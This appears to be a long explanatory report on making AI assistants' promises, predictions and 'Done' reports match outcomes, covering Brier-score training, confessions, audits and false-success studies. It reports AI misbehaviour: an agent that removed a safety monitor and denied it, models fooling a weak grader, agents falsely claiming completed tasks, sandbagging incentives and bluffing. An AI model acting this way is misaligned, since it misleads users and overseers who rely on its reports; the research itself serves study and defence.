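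Hedging everything also leaves users worse off. Suppose half of an assistant's fixes have a 95% chance of working and the other half have a 45% chance, but the assistant says every fix "should work, but I can't promise". The owner with 400 to lose knows only that 70% of the fixes work, so relies on none and gains nothing. If the assistant said "will work" only about the 95% fixes, that owner could rely on those and gain an average of 75 on each.

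Users don't need a number every time if they know the minimum chance at which the assistant says "will". If that minimum is 95%, anyone whose possible loss is less than 19 times the gain can rely on the promise. If it is 60%, only users whose possible loss is less than 1.5 times the gain can do so. Compensation lowers the chance a user needs before relying on a promise. If the company agreed to cover 300 of a loss of 400, the owner would need a 50% chance instead of 80%.

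All of this requires a realistic value for p, and a model's own estimate is often unrealistic. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated that 73% of its changes would succeed, but only 35% did. An owner with 100 to lose would rely on a 73% chance, but at the actual 35% would lose an average of 30 each time. The estimate should therefore come from the service's record of similar work, if it has one.

The strongest policy is for an assistant to promise an action only when it has arranged the action and the record makes success very likely. It should mention any remaining risks that could change what the user does and leave out the rest. Because it rarely knows G and L, it can describe the choice conditionally: "If another double charge would be serious, close the page until I've tested this."

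### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An assistant that promises a report for Friday when it has no scheduler is not being clear about its limits. An earlier version, OpenAI (2025), already told the assistant to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction and then try to follow the remaining ones. In the checkout case, the assistant would admit that it can't send anything on Friday and write what it can of the report on Thursday.

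A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the rules around five values, including honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, the assistant has to be as truthful about the odds of a fix as about whether it changed the code. Care includes doing work that people can rely on.

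The new version also addresses answers that please people at first and fail them later. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks GPT to consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences. For example, a promise on Thursday to deliver a report by 9:00 on Friday pleases the user, who is likely to overlook the possibility that it won't arrive.

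In 2025, the Model Spec also had a rule of thumb that the assistant should mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence the user's behaviour. This agrees closely with the reliance calculation, but the Model Spec advised the assistant to use ordinary language and give percentages only if the user asked.

Ordinary words for probability can mislead someone who has to make a decision. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their interpretations ranged from 20% to 80%. An owner who needs an 80% chance can't use a phrase like that to decide.

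Percentages are no better if the model invents them. "There's a 73% chance that this will work" sounds like a measurement, and it would have misled users of GPT-5.2-Codex more than "this might work". The advice against percentages is therefore sensible for figures a model makes up on the spot, but withholding a result that the service has counted would be a mistake. "Of the last 40 fixes like this, 34 held" gives the user both the odds and the amount of evidence behind them.

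OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October. If the advice against percentages survives, it should not stop an assistant from giving a useful figure, because it was a guideline, and Mowshowitz notes that guidelines are weak defaults that context can override. An owner's decision about whether to sell overnight is such a context. However, a developer's request for a confident tone might also be enough to override a guideline and remove a necessary caveat, which can harm users.

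Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An assistant promising to do something later when it has no scheduler is an obvious case. A fix with a 70% chance of working would make a better example, because the right answer depends on what the user has at stake.

The rules also describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the models don't always follow them. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* calls the Model Spec a target. In OpenAI's own compliance tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

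### Estimates, targets and commitments

In *Software Estimation* (2006), Steve McConnell distinguishes three things people mean by a date. An estimate is a prediction of how long the work will take, a target is a date somebody wants, and a commitment is a promise to deliver a defined scope and quality of work by a date.

In the checkout case, 9:00 is a target set by the user's plans for Friday, not by how long the report takes to write. An assistant that answers "by 9" only because the request said so has turned the target into a commitment without estimating how long the work will take. Its answer sounds like the result of planning even though it only repeats the time the user gave.

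With the log of 20 earlier reports, the assistant can better judge whether it will meet a deadline. The slowest report took three and a half hours, so a start at 5:30 would justify a commitment to 9:00. Only five of the 20 took 30 minutes or less, so if the user asked at 8:30 on Friday for a report by 9:00, the assistant should say that the full report will probably be late. Since a commitment also covers scope, it could offer a one-page summary by 9:00 and the rest by 11:00.

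If the assistant starts at 5:30, it will typically finish at about 6:10. It can still honestly commit to 9:00 if it presents that as the time by which the user can count on having the report. The extra time allows for delays. But it would be false to say "The report takes three and a half hours to write", because the assistant has good evidence that it usually takes far less. That estimate would mislead the user, who might pay someone else to do the work faster.

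Padding a deadline in order to finish early seems to impress people little more than finishing on time. In *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (2014), Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley compared people's reactions to broken, kept and exceeded promises. In one experiment, a partner promised to solve ten of a participant's puzzles, then solved fewer than ten, exactly ten, or more than ten. Participants thought worse of partners who fell short, but valued the extra help hardly more than a promise kept exactly. Gneezy and Epley found the same pattern when people recalled real promises or considered hypothetical ones.

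These results support allowing enough time to avoid a late report, but they give no reason to exaggerate how long it will take. The participants were judging people, and users may react differently to software. Early delivery can also be useful in ways that ratings of gratitude don't measure, since a user who has the report at 6:30 can act on it before the shop gets busy. The assistant can allow for delays and still help the user plan for early delivery by giving two times: "It will probably arrive by 6:30, and you can count on having it by 9."

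### Warning, correcting and repairing

Suppose the job crashes at 7:10 on Friday and the user has a meeting at 9:15. They would lose 400 by going into the meeting without the report, but only 100 if they had enough notice to move the meeting. A timely warning therefore saves them 300 if the report is late. If the user loses 15 by responding to a warning, whether or not the report is late, the assistant should warn them as soon as the chance of lateness exceeds 15/300, or 5%. If the assistant waits until the deadline has passed, the user loses nearly all the benefit of a warning.

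Reliable warnings also let users act on less certain assurances. If half of all failures came with a warning that reduced the loss from 400 to 100, the average loss would be 250. A user with 100 to gain would then need a 71% chance of success to break even, instead of 80%, ignoring the small losses from false alarms.

As with a promise, an assistant should offer a warning only if something is in place to deliver it. A plain chatbot can't send one, and an agent whose job has crashed can't report the crash. The safer design is a small separate program that doesn't depend on the model, checks at 8:00 whether the report exists, and messages the user if it doesn't. If the service needs the user's approval to send messages, the assistant should get it on Thursday for both the report and the warning.

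An assistant that discovers it said something false should correct it, even if the user hasn't noticed. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the October version of the Model Spec, models should make errors and risks visible. The correction should be specific. An owner who reads "I told you at 10:40 yesterday that I'd fixed the double charges, but the page kept making them until 7:15 today" knows which orders to check, while "I found another issue and fixed it" hides that "Done" was wrong.

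An assistant that misses a deadline should reduce the harm, and a new promise doesn't do that by itself. ChatGPT users who waited weeks for files received one new deadline after another. A missed deadline is evidence that the assistant misjudged the work or its own ability to do it, so a new deadline needs new grounds, such as a job that is now running and half finished. The assistant should send whatever is ready and ask the user to decide whether it should finish the rest, since a full report may be useless after the meeting it was meant for.

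If customers have paid twice, the assistant can list the affected orders and prepare the refunds, but it needs permission to issue them or to close the checkout page. OpenAI says that since September 2025 its Model Spec has included a principle that agents should act within a scope agreed with the user. The owner could agree on Thursday that the assistant may close the page if it detects another double charge. That would limit the damage even if nobody was awake.

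### Rewriting the checkout answer

The original answer was "Done. The fix will work, and I'll send the report by 9." How to improve it depends on what the assistant has done. Suppose it found that pressing the Pay button twice charged the card twice, and it reproduced the fault. It then changed the live page and could no longer reproduce the fault. It also has a record of 40 similar fixes, has scheduled the report for 5:30 and has set up a separate check for 8:00.

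| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "Done." | "I've changed the live checkout page so that pressing Pay twice no longer charges the card twice. I could reproduce the fault before the change, and now I can't." |
| "The fix will work" | "There may be another cause. Of the last 40 payment fixes like this, 34 held. If more double charges would be a serious problem, close the page until you've checked some real payments." |
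| "I'll send the report by 9." | "You'll have the report by 9:00 tomorrow. I've scheduled it to start at 5:30. If it isn't ready by 8:00, you'll get a message." |

A success rate of 85% (34 out of 40) would be enough for the owner who would lose 400 but not for the one who would lose 1,900, so the rewritten prediction gives both what they need to decide. The promise to deliver the report needs no percentage, because the early start makes a late report unlikely and the message at 8:00 would leave time to change plans.

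If the assistant had written the fix but not installed it, it should replace "Done" with "I've written a fix, but it isn't on the live page yet, so the page can still charge customers twice." If it were a plain chatbot with no scheduler, it could write the report before ending its turn and, instead of making the promise, say "Here's the report as of this morning. I can't send you anything tomorrow, because I only run when you write to me. If you paste in tonight's payments tomorrow, I'll add them."

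## How can a model be trained to give assurances that match its results?

The rewritten checkout answer relied on a record of 40 earlier fixes because models' own estimates are so often too high. Developers can also try to make those estimates more accurate, mostly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. If the score depends on whether the model's assurances turn out to be true, training encourages accurate ones.

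### Why honesty gets the best Brier score

Suppose a fix has a 70% chance of working and the model has to give a probability that it will work. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the fix works, 0 if it fails), so lower is better. A probability of 0.7 scores 0.3², or 0.09, when the fix works and 0.7², or 0.49, when it fails, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A probability of 1.0 scores 0 when the fix works and 1 when it fails, for an average of 0.30.

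The same holds for any true chance p and stated chance q. The average cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on what the model says. The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest statement always has the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome matters because, if the penalty were the plain gap, a model with a 70% chance of success would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1.0. It would therefore learn to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

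The grader only compares statements with outcomes, so it doesn't need p. It also has no access to what the model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a reward based only on behaviour cannot directly reward an agent for saying what it believes, but that an agent rewarded for being right does best by saying what it thinks is most likely. Its example is a football referee who trusts the linesmen and is rewarded for every call that an infallible video review later confirms. The referee should always follow the linesmen, even though some calls will be wrong.

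### Rewarding correct answers and calibration together

The Brier score has a loophole if it is the whole reward. A model could write a fix that can't possibly work, give it a 0% chance, and score perfectly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by also paying for correct answers:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

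| Result and stated chance | Ordinary reward | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 90% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Correct, 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 90% | 0 | −0.81 |

A model that states the true chance p that its answer is correct earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. It earns 0.49 on average for a fix with a 70% chance of working, and nothing for a deliberate failure.

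Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic rule, would not work here. Its penalty has no upper limit, and an honest 50% estimate would score about −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to fail on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

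| Training | Correct answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time and overconfident by 37 points, so it must have claimed near certainty about almost everything. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced this calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the Brier term nearly eliminated the error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. In a separate run on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

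The last column shows that stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on unfamiliar kinds of question, so a model trained this way on trivia could badly misjudge how confident to be about payment fixes. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

### Scoring confidence on the outcome of a whole task

A grader can mark a trivia answer immediately, but an agent can take many sensible steps and still fail at its task. Hathidara therefore had an agent state, at every step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. The reward depended on how closely each stated chance matched the final result.

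Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on recordings of earlier attempts in three simulated environments. The figures are AUROC scores, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Using only step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

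The last column shows why such scores need careful interpretation. In two environments, a formula based only on how far the attempt had gone and how much the agent had written scored higher than the trained agent, probably because failing attempts tend to run long. After Hathidara adjusted for this, the trained agent's confidence was still somewhat informative (0.63 to 0.81), while the untrained agent's carried almost no information.

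He then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but the agent's average confidence also fell, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, so much of the improvement came from learning that it usually fails. An agent that always gave 5.7% as its confidence would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

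The agent's most confident early statements are better evidence that it learned something more. Before training, 49% of the most confident 10% came from successful attempts, and after training 56% to 66% did. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks, so the training did not make it less capable.

The agent got better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. In ALFWorld it did not get detectably better at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones, though in TextWorld it improved at this in the first few steps. In the checkout case, such training would help more on Thursday, when the assistant decides what to promise, than overnight, when it must notice that this job is going wrong.

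### Making the words match the number

In both experiments, the reward depends on a number the model writes in a marked field, and not on the sentence the user reads. A model could put 70% in the field, write "The fix will work", and get the same reward as if it had written "The fix may work". Training could therefore make its numbers accurate without making its everyday language any less confident.

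A model trained to express doubt in one way may not learn to express it in another. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training cut the gap between Llama-3-8B's stated confidence and its accuracy from 52 points to 4.5. But training the model to state its confidence as a number changed its internal processing to a different depth than training it to insert an uncertainty marker.

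One solution is to train a model's confidence scores first and then choose wording to match them. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. A second model then rewrote the text with hedging phrases chosen to fit each score. They kept the steps separate partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat one phrase, and partly so that developers could change the style without retraining. Human judges preferred the resulting language to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average.

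However, these scores were mainly trained to match how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, and a model can be consistent while writing the same broken fix every time. Liu and colleagues added a smaller reward for matching correctness, which a developer of a coding assistant would probably want to make the main reward.

For the rewriting step, a developer also needs to know what each phrase means to readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a dictionary with up to 180 ratings for each hedging phrase. The dictionary keeps the spread of the ratings as well as the average, because people disagree so much about phrases like "serious possibility". But the raters were language models, so a developer would still have to check the dictionary against human readers.

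A more direct method would be to apply the Brier score to the probability readers infer from the sentence. Suppose they take "The fix will work" to mean 97% and "The fix will probably work" to mean 75%. If the true chance is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 + 0.27², or about 0.28, for the first sentence and about 0.21 for the second. Damani and colleagues mention similar earlier work by Stengel-Eskin and others, in which a model's reward depended on how confident a listener thought it was. The simplest option is for the runtime to allow "will" only when the estimate is at least 95%, which needs no further training.

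### Confessions

An agent may report "Done" after skipping half the work, and confidence scores don't help with that. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method aimed at this kind of problem. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got for cheating.

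OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

The confession grader can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting a fault is usually easier than constructing a lie, and that an admission is easy to verify because it shows the grader where to look. If a lie would fool the grader half the time, the model does better by confessing as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

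An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this argument. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by adding labels like "(12)" to sentences of the wrong length. The same grader scored the confessions, but they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

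It is less clear how much training improves on simply asking for a confession. In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that when the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken. On one test, which checked for deliberately poor performance, confessions seemed to get worse with training, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why.

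The timing of a request for a self-report may also matter. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a self-report that the model wrote in the same output as its answer, without having been trained to give one. This self-report mirrored the prose, so a misleading "Done" would probably come with a misleading self-report.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four habits nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations, in answer to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. If an assistant falsely confessed after a fifth of its good fixes, a shop owner would soon start ignoring its confessions.

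Confession training changes the same model that does the work, so it could affect the work too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter to do the honest reporting. The adapter is a small add-on to the model that stays switched off until the main answer is complete.

A confession won't reveal a fault that the model is unaware of, and OpenAI found that most missed confessions were of this kind. Confessions also don't stop the misbehaviour or correct the main answer, so the user may still be told that the work is done when it isn't. A service could request the confession before it delivers the agent's message, and send the agent back to work if the confession contradicts the message.

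### Rewarding an honest report

Developers could instead train the agent to write an honest main report. Many training tasks give it no reason to do so. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two attempts at a task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips. In both, a tool rejected the first delivery. One agent apologised for the error, and the other told the user it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the job. The grader checked only the final result, so both earned full reward.

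A grader could instead check the report against the agent's record. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a report as unfaithful if it claims a completion that the record doesn't support. Rewarding the agent when its report matches the record would penalize false completion reports, but an agent could also earn that reward by failing every task and admitting it. The Brier score has the same loophole, and the remedy in both cases is to reward the work as well.

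Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the work and the report separately. They propose testing the grader with three reports on identical work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the work, but the accurate report should get the most for honesty. In one case, an agent said it had added pop-up hints in seven places when it had finished only six. In a good correction, the agent would report the six and say that the seventh is unfinished. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but hide real progress. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector of false claims may learn to evade it. Nobody has yet tested whether their proposal works.

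One existing training task of this kind is "prove-your-work", from *Signed RL Environments* (2026). An agent has to report test results honestly, and the easy way to look finished breaks a requirement that appears only in the record. Such tasks also need to be hard enough. Smyth and colleagues point out that if the work in training is always easy, models will do everything they report, and training cannot distinguish models that value finishing from those that value saying they have finished.

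A model's honesty becomes unpredictable when the reward ignores it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had learned from examples to admit failure and trained it on arithmetic puzzles in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 resulting versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures and falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of them. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only tiny rounding errors, made the admission rate vary between 19% and 85%.

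Feng and colleagues made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. This reduced the small model's success at the puzzles, though a larger model improved slightly. Their results also mean that a developer can't assume a retrained model is as honest as the last one just because it solves as many problems.

### Promising only easy things

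A model can improve its score without becoming more useful if only the promises it chooses to make are scored. A fix with a 95% chance of working has an average Brier score of about 0.05, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for one with a 50% chance, so the model will score best by promising little.

Developers can prevent this by scoring every request, including those the assistant declines, but they must decide how much reward to give a refusal. Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, an honest attempt with probability p of success earns p² on average. If a refusal earned 0.25, the model would earn more by refusing any request it had less than a 50% chance of completing successfully. The right reward for refusing can also change as the model learns. During training, *UCPO* (2026) adjusts the reward for expressing uncertainty according to the model's progress and the difficulty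 of the question.

### Hedging everything

An assistant can also give every fix the same cautious estimate. In the earlier example, where half the fixes had a 95% chance of working and half had a 45% chance, saying 70% every time gives an average Brier score of 0.21. Giving each kind of fix its own correct estimate lowers the score to about 0.15, and lower is better. The Brier score therefore favors the more useful answer, but a developer who looks only at calibration error won't see the difference.

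### Doing worse work to match a low forecast

An agent that forecasts its own success before it finishes a task can influence whether the forecast comes true. If it gives itself a 30% chance of success and is scored on the Brier score alone, its penalty would be 0.49 for succeeding and 0.09 for failing, so it would get a better score by failing.

With the added reward for success, succeeding earns 0.51 and failing earns −0.09. In general, success earns 2q more than failure, where q is the forecast. The agent never gains by failing, but it has little reason to try after a very low forecast, because success earns only 0.10 more than failure when the forecast is 5%, and nothing more when it is 0%. Hathidara's agent made forecasts as it worked, under a similar reward, and its success rate held steady, so it showed no sign of sabotage. A developer could still give success more weight, or have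 a separate model make the forecast so that the agent doing the work gains nothing by matching it.

Deadlines create a similar incentive. An assistant scored on how closely it hits its predicted time of 9:00 could finish the report at 6:10 and hold it until then. The score should penalise late delivery but not early delivery.

### Outcomes that nobody can verify

All these rewards depend on establishing what happened, and software tests don't always do that. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that code can pass its tests without solving the problem, which rewards the wrong behaviour. These false passes also distort the model's estimates. If 35% of an assistant's fixes work, and the tests pass all of those plus 20% of the broken ones, 48% will pass. A model trained on those results will learn to estimate a 48% chance of success, and will look perfectly calibrated when measured against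 the same tests.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when models have to be rewarded for a claim that can't be checked. They showed models a program and asked whether it was correct or buggy. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input that made the program fail, which a test could confirm. Testing can't prove that a program is correct, so models were rewarded every time they answered "correct", even when they were bluffing.

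Suppose a model earns a reward of b for calling a program correct and r for giving a working example of a bug, and its examples work a fraction p of the time. Looking for the bug earns more reward on average when pr is greater than b. One of the models tested started with a p of about 0.74, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Across seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, most runs well below this threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time, and no run above it did.

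Rewarding models much more for finding bugs caused the opposite problem. When pr was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An assistant trained that way would tell many shop owners that their working checkout pages were broken.

Bottman and Oblomkov got better results by giving a large reward for confirmed bugs at first and reducing the reward once the model had become good at finding them. On one set of logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, while those trained with the smaller reward from the start were at most 47% honest by the end.

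For the checkout page, a developer could reward the assistant for claims that someone can check, such as "I placed 50 test orders and none was charged twice." The developer can confirm that from a log the same day, but it may take months to find out whether "The fix will work" was true.

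## How can someone check whether an assistant's assurances hold up?

An audit can check whether an assistant's assurances hold up by comparing a sample of them with what happened. A developer needs one even after rewarding honest assurances during training, because the assistant may not give them once customers are using it. An outside researcher or a business that has bought the assistant can also run an audit if they can get the records.

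### The audit, step by step

An auditor should decide what would count as success before looking at any results. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our assistant keeps its promises" specifies none of these. "In November, the assistant delivered at least 90% of the reports it had promised by a stated time" comes much closer, if a mail server recorded the deliveries.

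The auditor then collects a random sample of conversations, including those in which the assistant declined to commit, and copies out every assurance word for word. Whoever does this should not know what the assistant could do or how things turned out, because that could affect what they count. A keyword search can miss assurances. Tang and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the chat-log replies with an empty commitment contained none of the promise-like phrases they searched for. Their extraction model also missed promises in about three in ten of the replies where people found one, so an auditor should read some of the replies in which such a model finds no promise.

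Each assurance then gets two labels, one for its kind and one for its firmness, or how certain it sounds. Plain statements should count as firm even without a word like "definitely". In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), the small model's output expressed certainty only through plain statements, never with "must" or "should".

Next, the auditor writes down what evidence would settle the assurance and when it will be available. These are the entries for the checkout example, with invented results as of 9:00 on Friday:

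| | "Done" | "The fix will work" | "I'll send the report by 9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Completion report | Prediction | Promise |
| Firmness | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Evidence | The code on the live page when the assistant replied | Charges for the next 600 orders | A report on the double charges, with its delivery time |
| Who has the record | The shop's hosting company | The payment company | The mail server |
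| When it will be clear | Immediately | After 600 orders, or at the first double charge | 9:00 on Friday |
| Result | True: the new code was live | Unsettled: 50 orders, no double charges | Kept: it arrived at 8:40 |

The prediction has to cover 600 orders because the fault double-charged one order in 200. If the fix did nothing, the chance of 600 orders without a double charge would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. A double charge before the 600th order would prove the prediction wrong right away.

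None of the records in the table comes from the assistant. An agent's own log can omit things, as in Zhao's invented example, where the log lists three emails but the mail gateway shows four. Cryptographic signatures can reveal later changes to a log, but not an email the log never recorded. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own runtime exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the runtime exposed all 28. Transcripts were enough for OverclaimBench, which mainly required a record of which files an agent had opened in a test. An assistant's own list of open promises can help an auditor find promises, but can't show that the assistant kept them.

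Sometimes the evidence is missing. If the mail server's log for Friday is lost, the auditor can't call the promise broken, because the report may have arrived. Zhao would call the promise undecidable and name the missing record, and *ClaimReceipt* (2026) likewise treats missing evidence as a reason to give no verdict. The audit should report how many assurances it couldn't settle. If an assistant kept 170 promises and broke 30, and 20 more are unsettled, it kept between 77% and 86% of them all.

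### What to measure

Results for promises, predictions and completion reports should be kept separate, because an assistant that always delivers on time may still misreport what it did. Four measures cover most of what a user needs to know.

The share of promises kept is the number kept divided by the number that came due, leaving out any promises the user released the assistant from.

An auditor can group assurances by wording and check how often those with "will", "should" or "might" turned out to be true. If fixes hold 80% of the time when the assistant says "will" and 78% when it says "should", the user learns almost nothing from its choice of word. The auditor can also compare each rate with the probability that readers take the word to mean. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes such probabilities from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. These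 are averages, so they hide the kind of disagreement Kent found among his colleagues.

The share of shortfalls disclosed is the fraction of missed deadlines and unfinished tasks that the assistant admitted to. Only admissions it made without being asked should count.

The last measure is over-refusal, as a share of the requests the assistant could have served. Without it, the share of promises kept means little, because promising only easy things raises it. Suppose two assistants each receive 250 requests for later work, all of which they could do:

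| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 200 | 50 |
| Kept | 170 | 49 |
| Share of promises kept | 85% | 98% |
| Over-refusal | 20% | 80% |
| Share of all requests fulfilled | 68% | 20% |

A business that chose Assistant B for its 98% would have to find someone else to do most of the work. It might still prefer B if a broken promise would do it far more harm than a refusal, but it needs both figures to decide.

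### How often agents falsely report success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what agents told users after failing a task. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent says it completed a task but the state of the system shows it didn't, such as when an airline agent announces a refund that isn't in the database.

Most of the data came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Eight models made 9,876 attempts at its tasks and failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted the failures by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to" in the agent's last message. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

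Advani also used AppWorld, in which agents work with simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so he didn't need to interpret their wording. He kept only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail", because the others recorded "success" every time they finished.

| Setting | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
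|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | none |

In 36% of failures across the customer-service tasks, the assistant wrongly reported success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking. The share was low in telecoms tasks, possibly because the simulated customer could also check the result. But telecoms was the only setting where the customer could do this, so something else about those tasks could explain the low share.

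These are shares of failed runs, but a user who reads "Done" wants to know how often that message is false. In the customer-service runs, about 7% of claims of success were false, assuming every successful run also ended with such a claim. In AppWorld, the two agent designs recorded "success" 2,014 times but had failed in 1,425 of those runs, or 71%. The AppWorld agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o, so agents on newer models may well do better.

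### Why judges missed false success

Companies often monitor agents with a judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several sets of instructions. On the customer-service tasks, no judge scored above an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, didn't raise the top score.

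Confident closing messages seem to have misled the judges Advani tested. Advani compared three of the five judges on this, and they scored runs that ended with words like "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended by admitting failure. Removing the closing message improved four of the five judges, though only slightly.

On AppWorld the best judge scored 0.54, which is close to guessing but doesn't show that it judged poorly. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from admitted failures. The agent had failed in all of these runs, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and scored 0.5.

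Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 to 0.37, which means it rated the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures. These agents wrote no closing message, and Advani thinks the judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of success. The agents behind the false successes may also have gotten further before failing.

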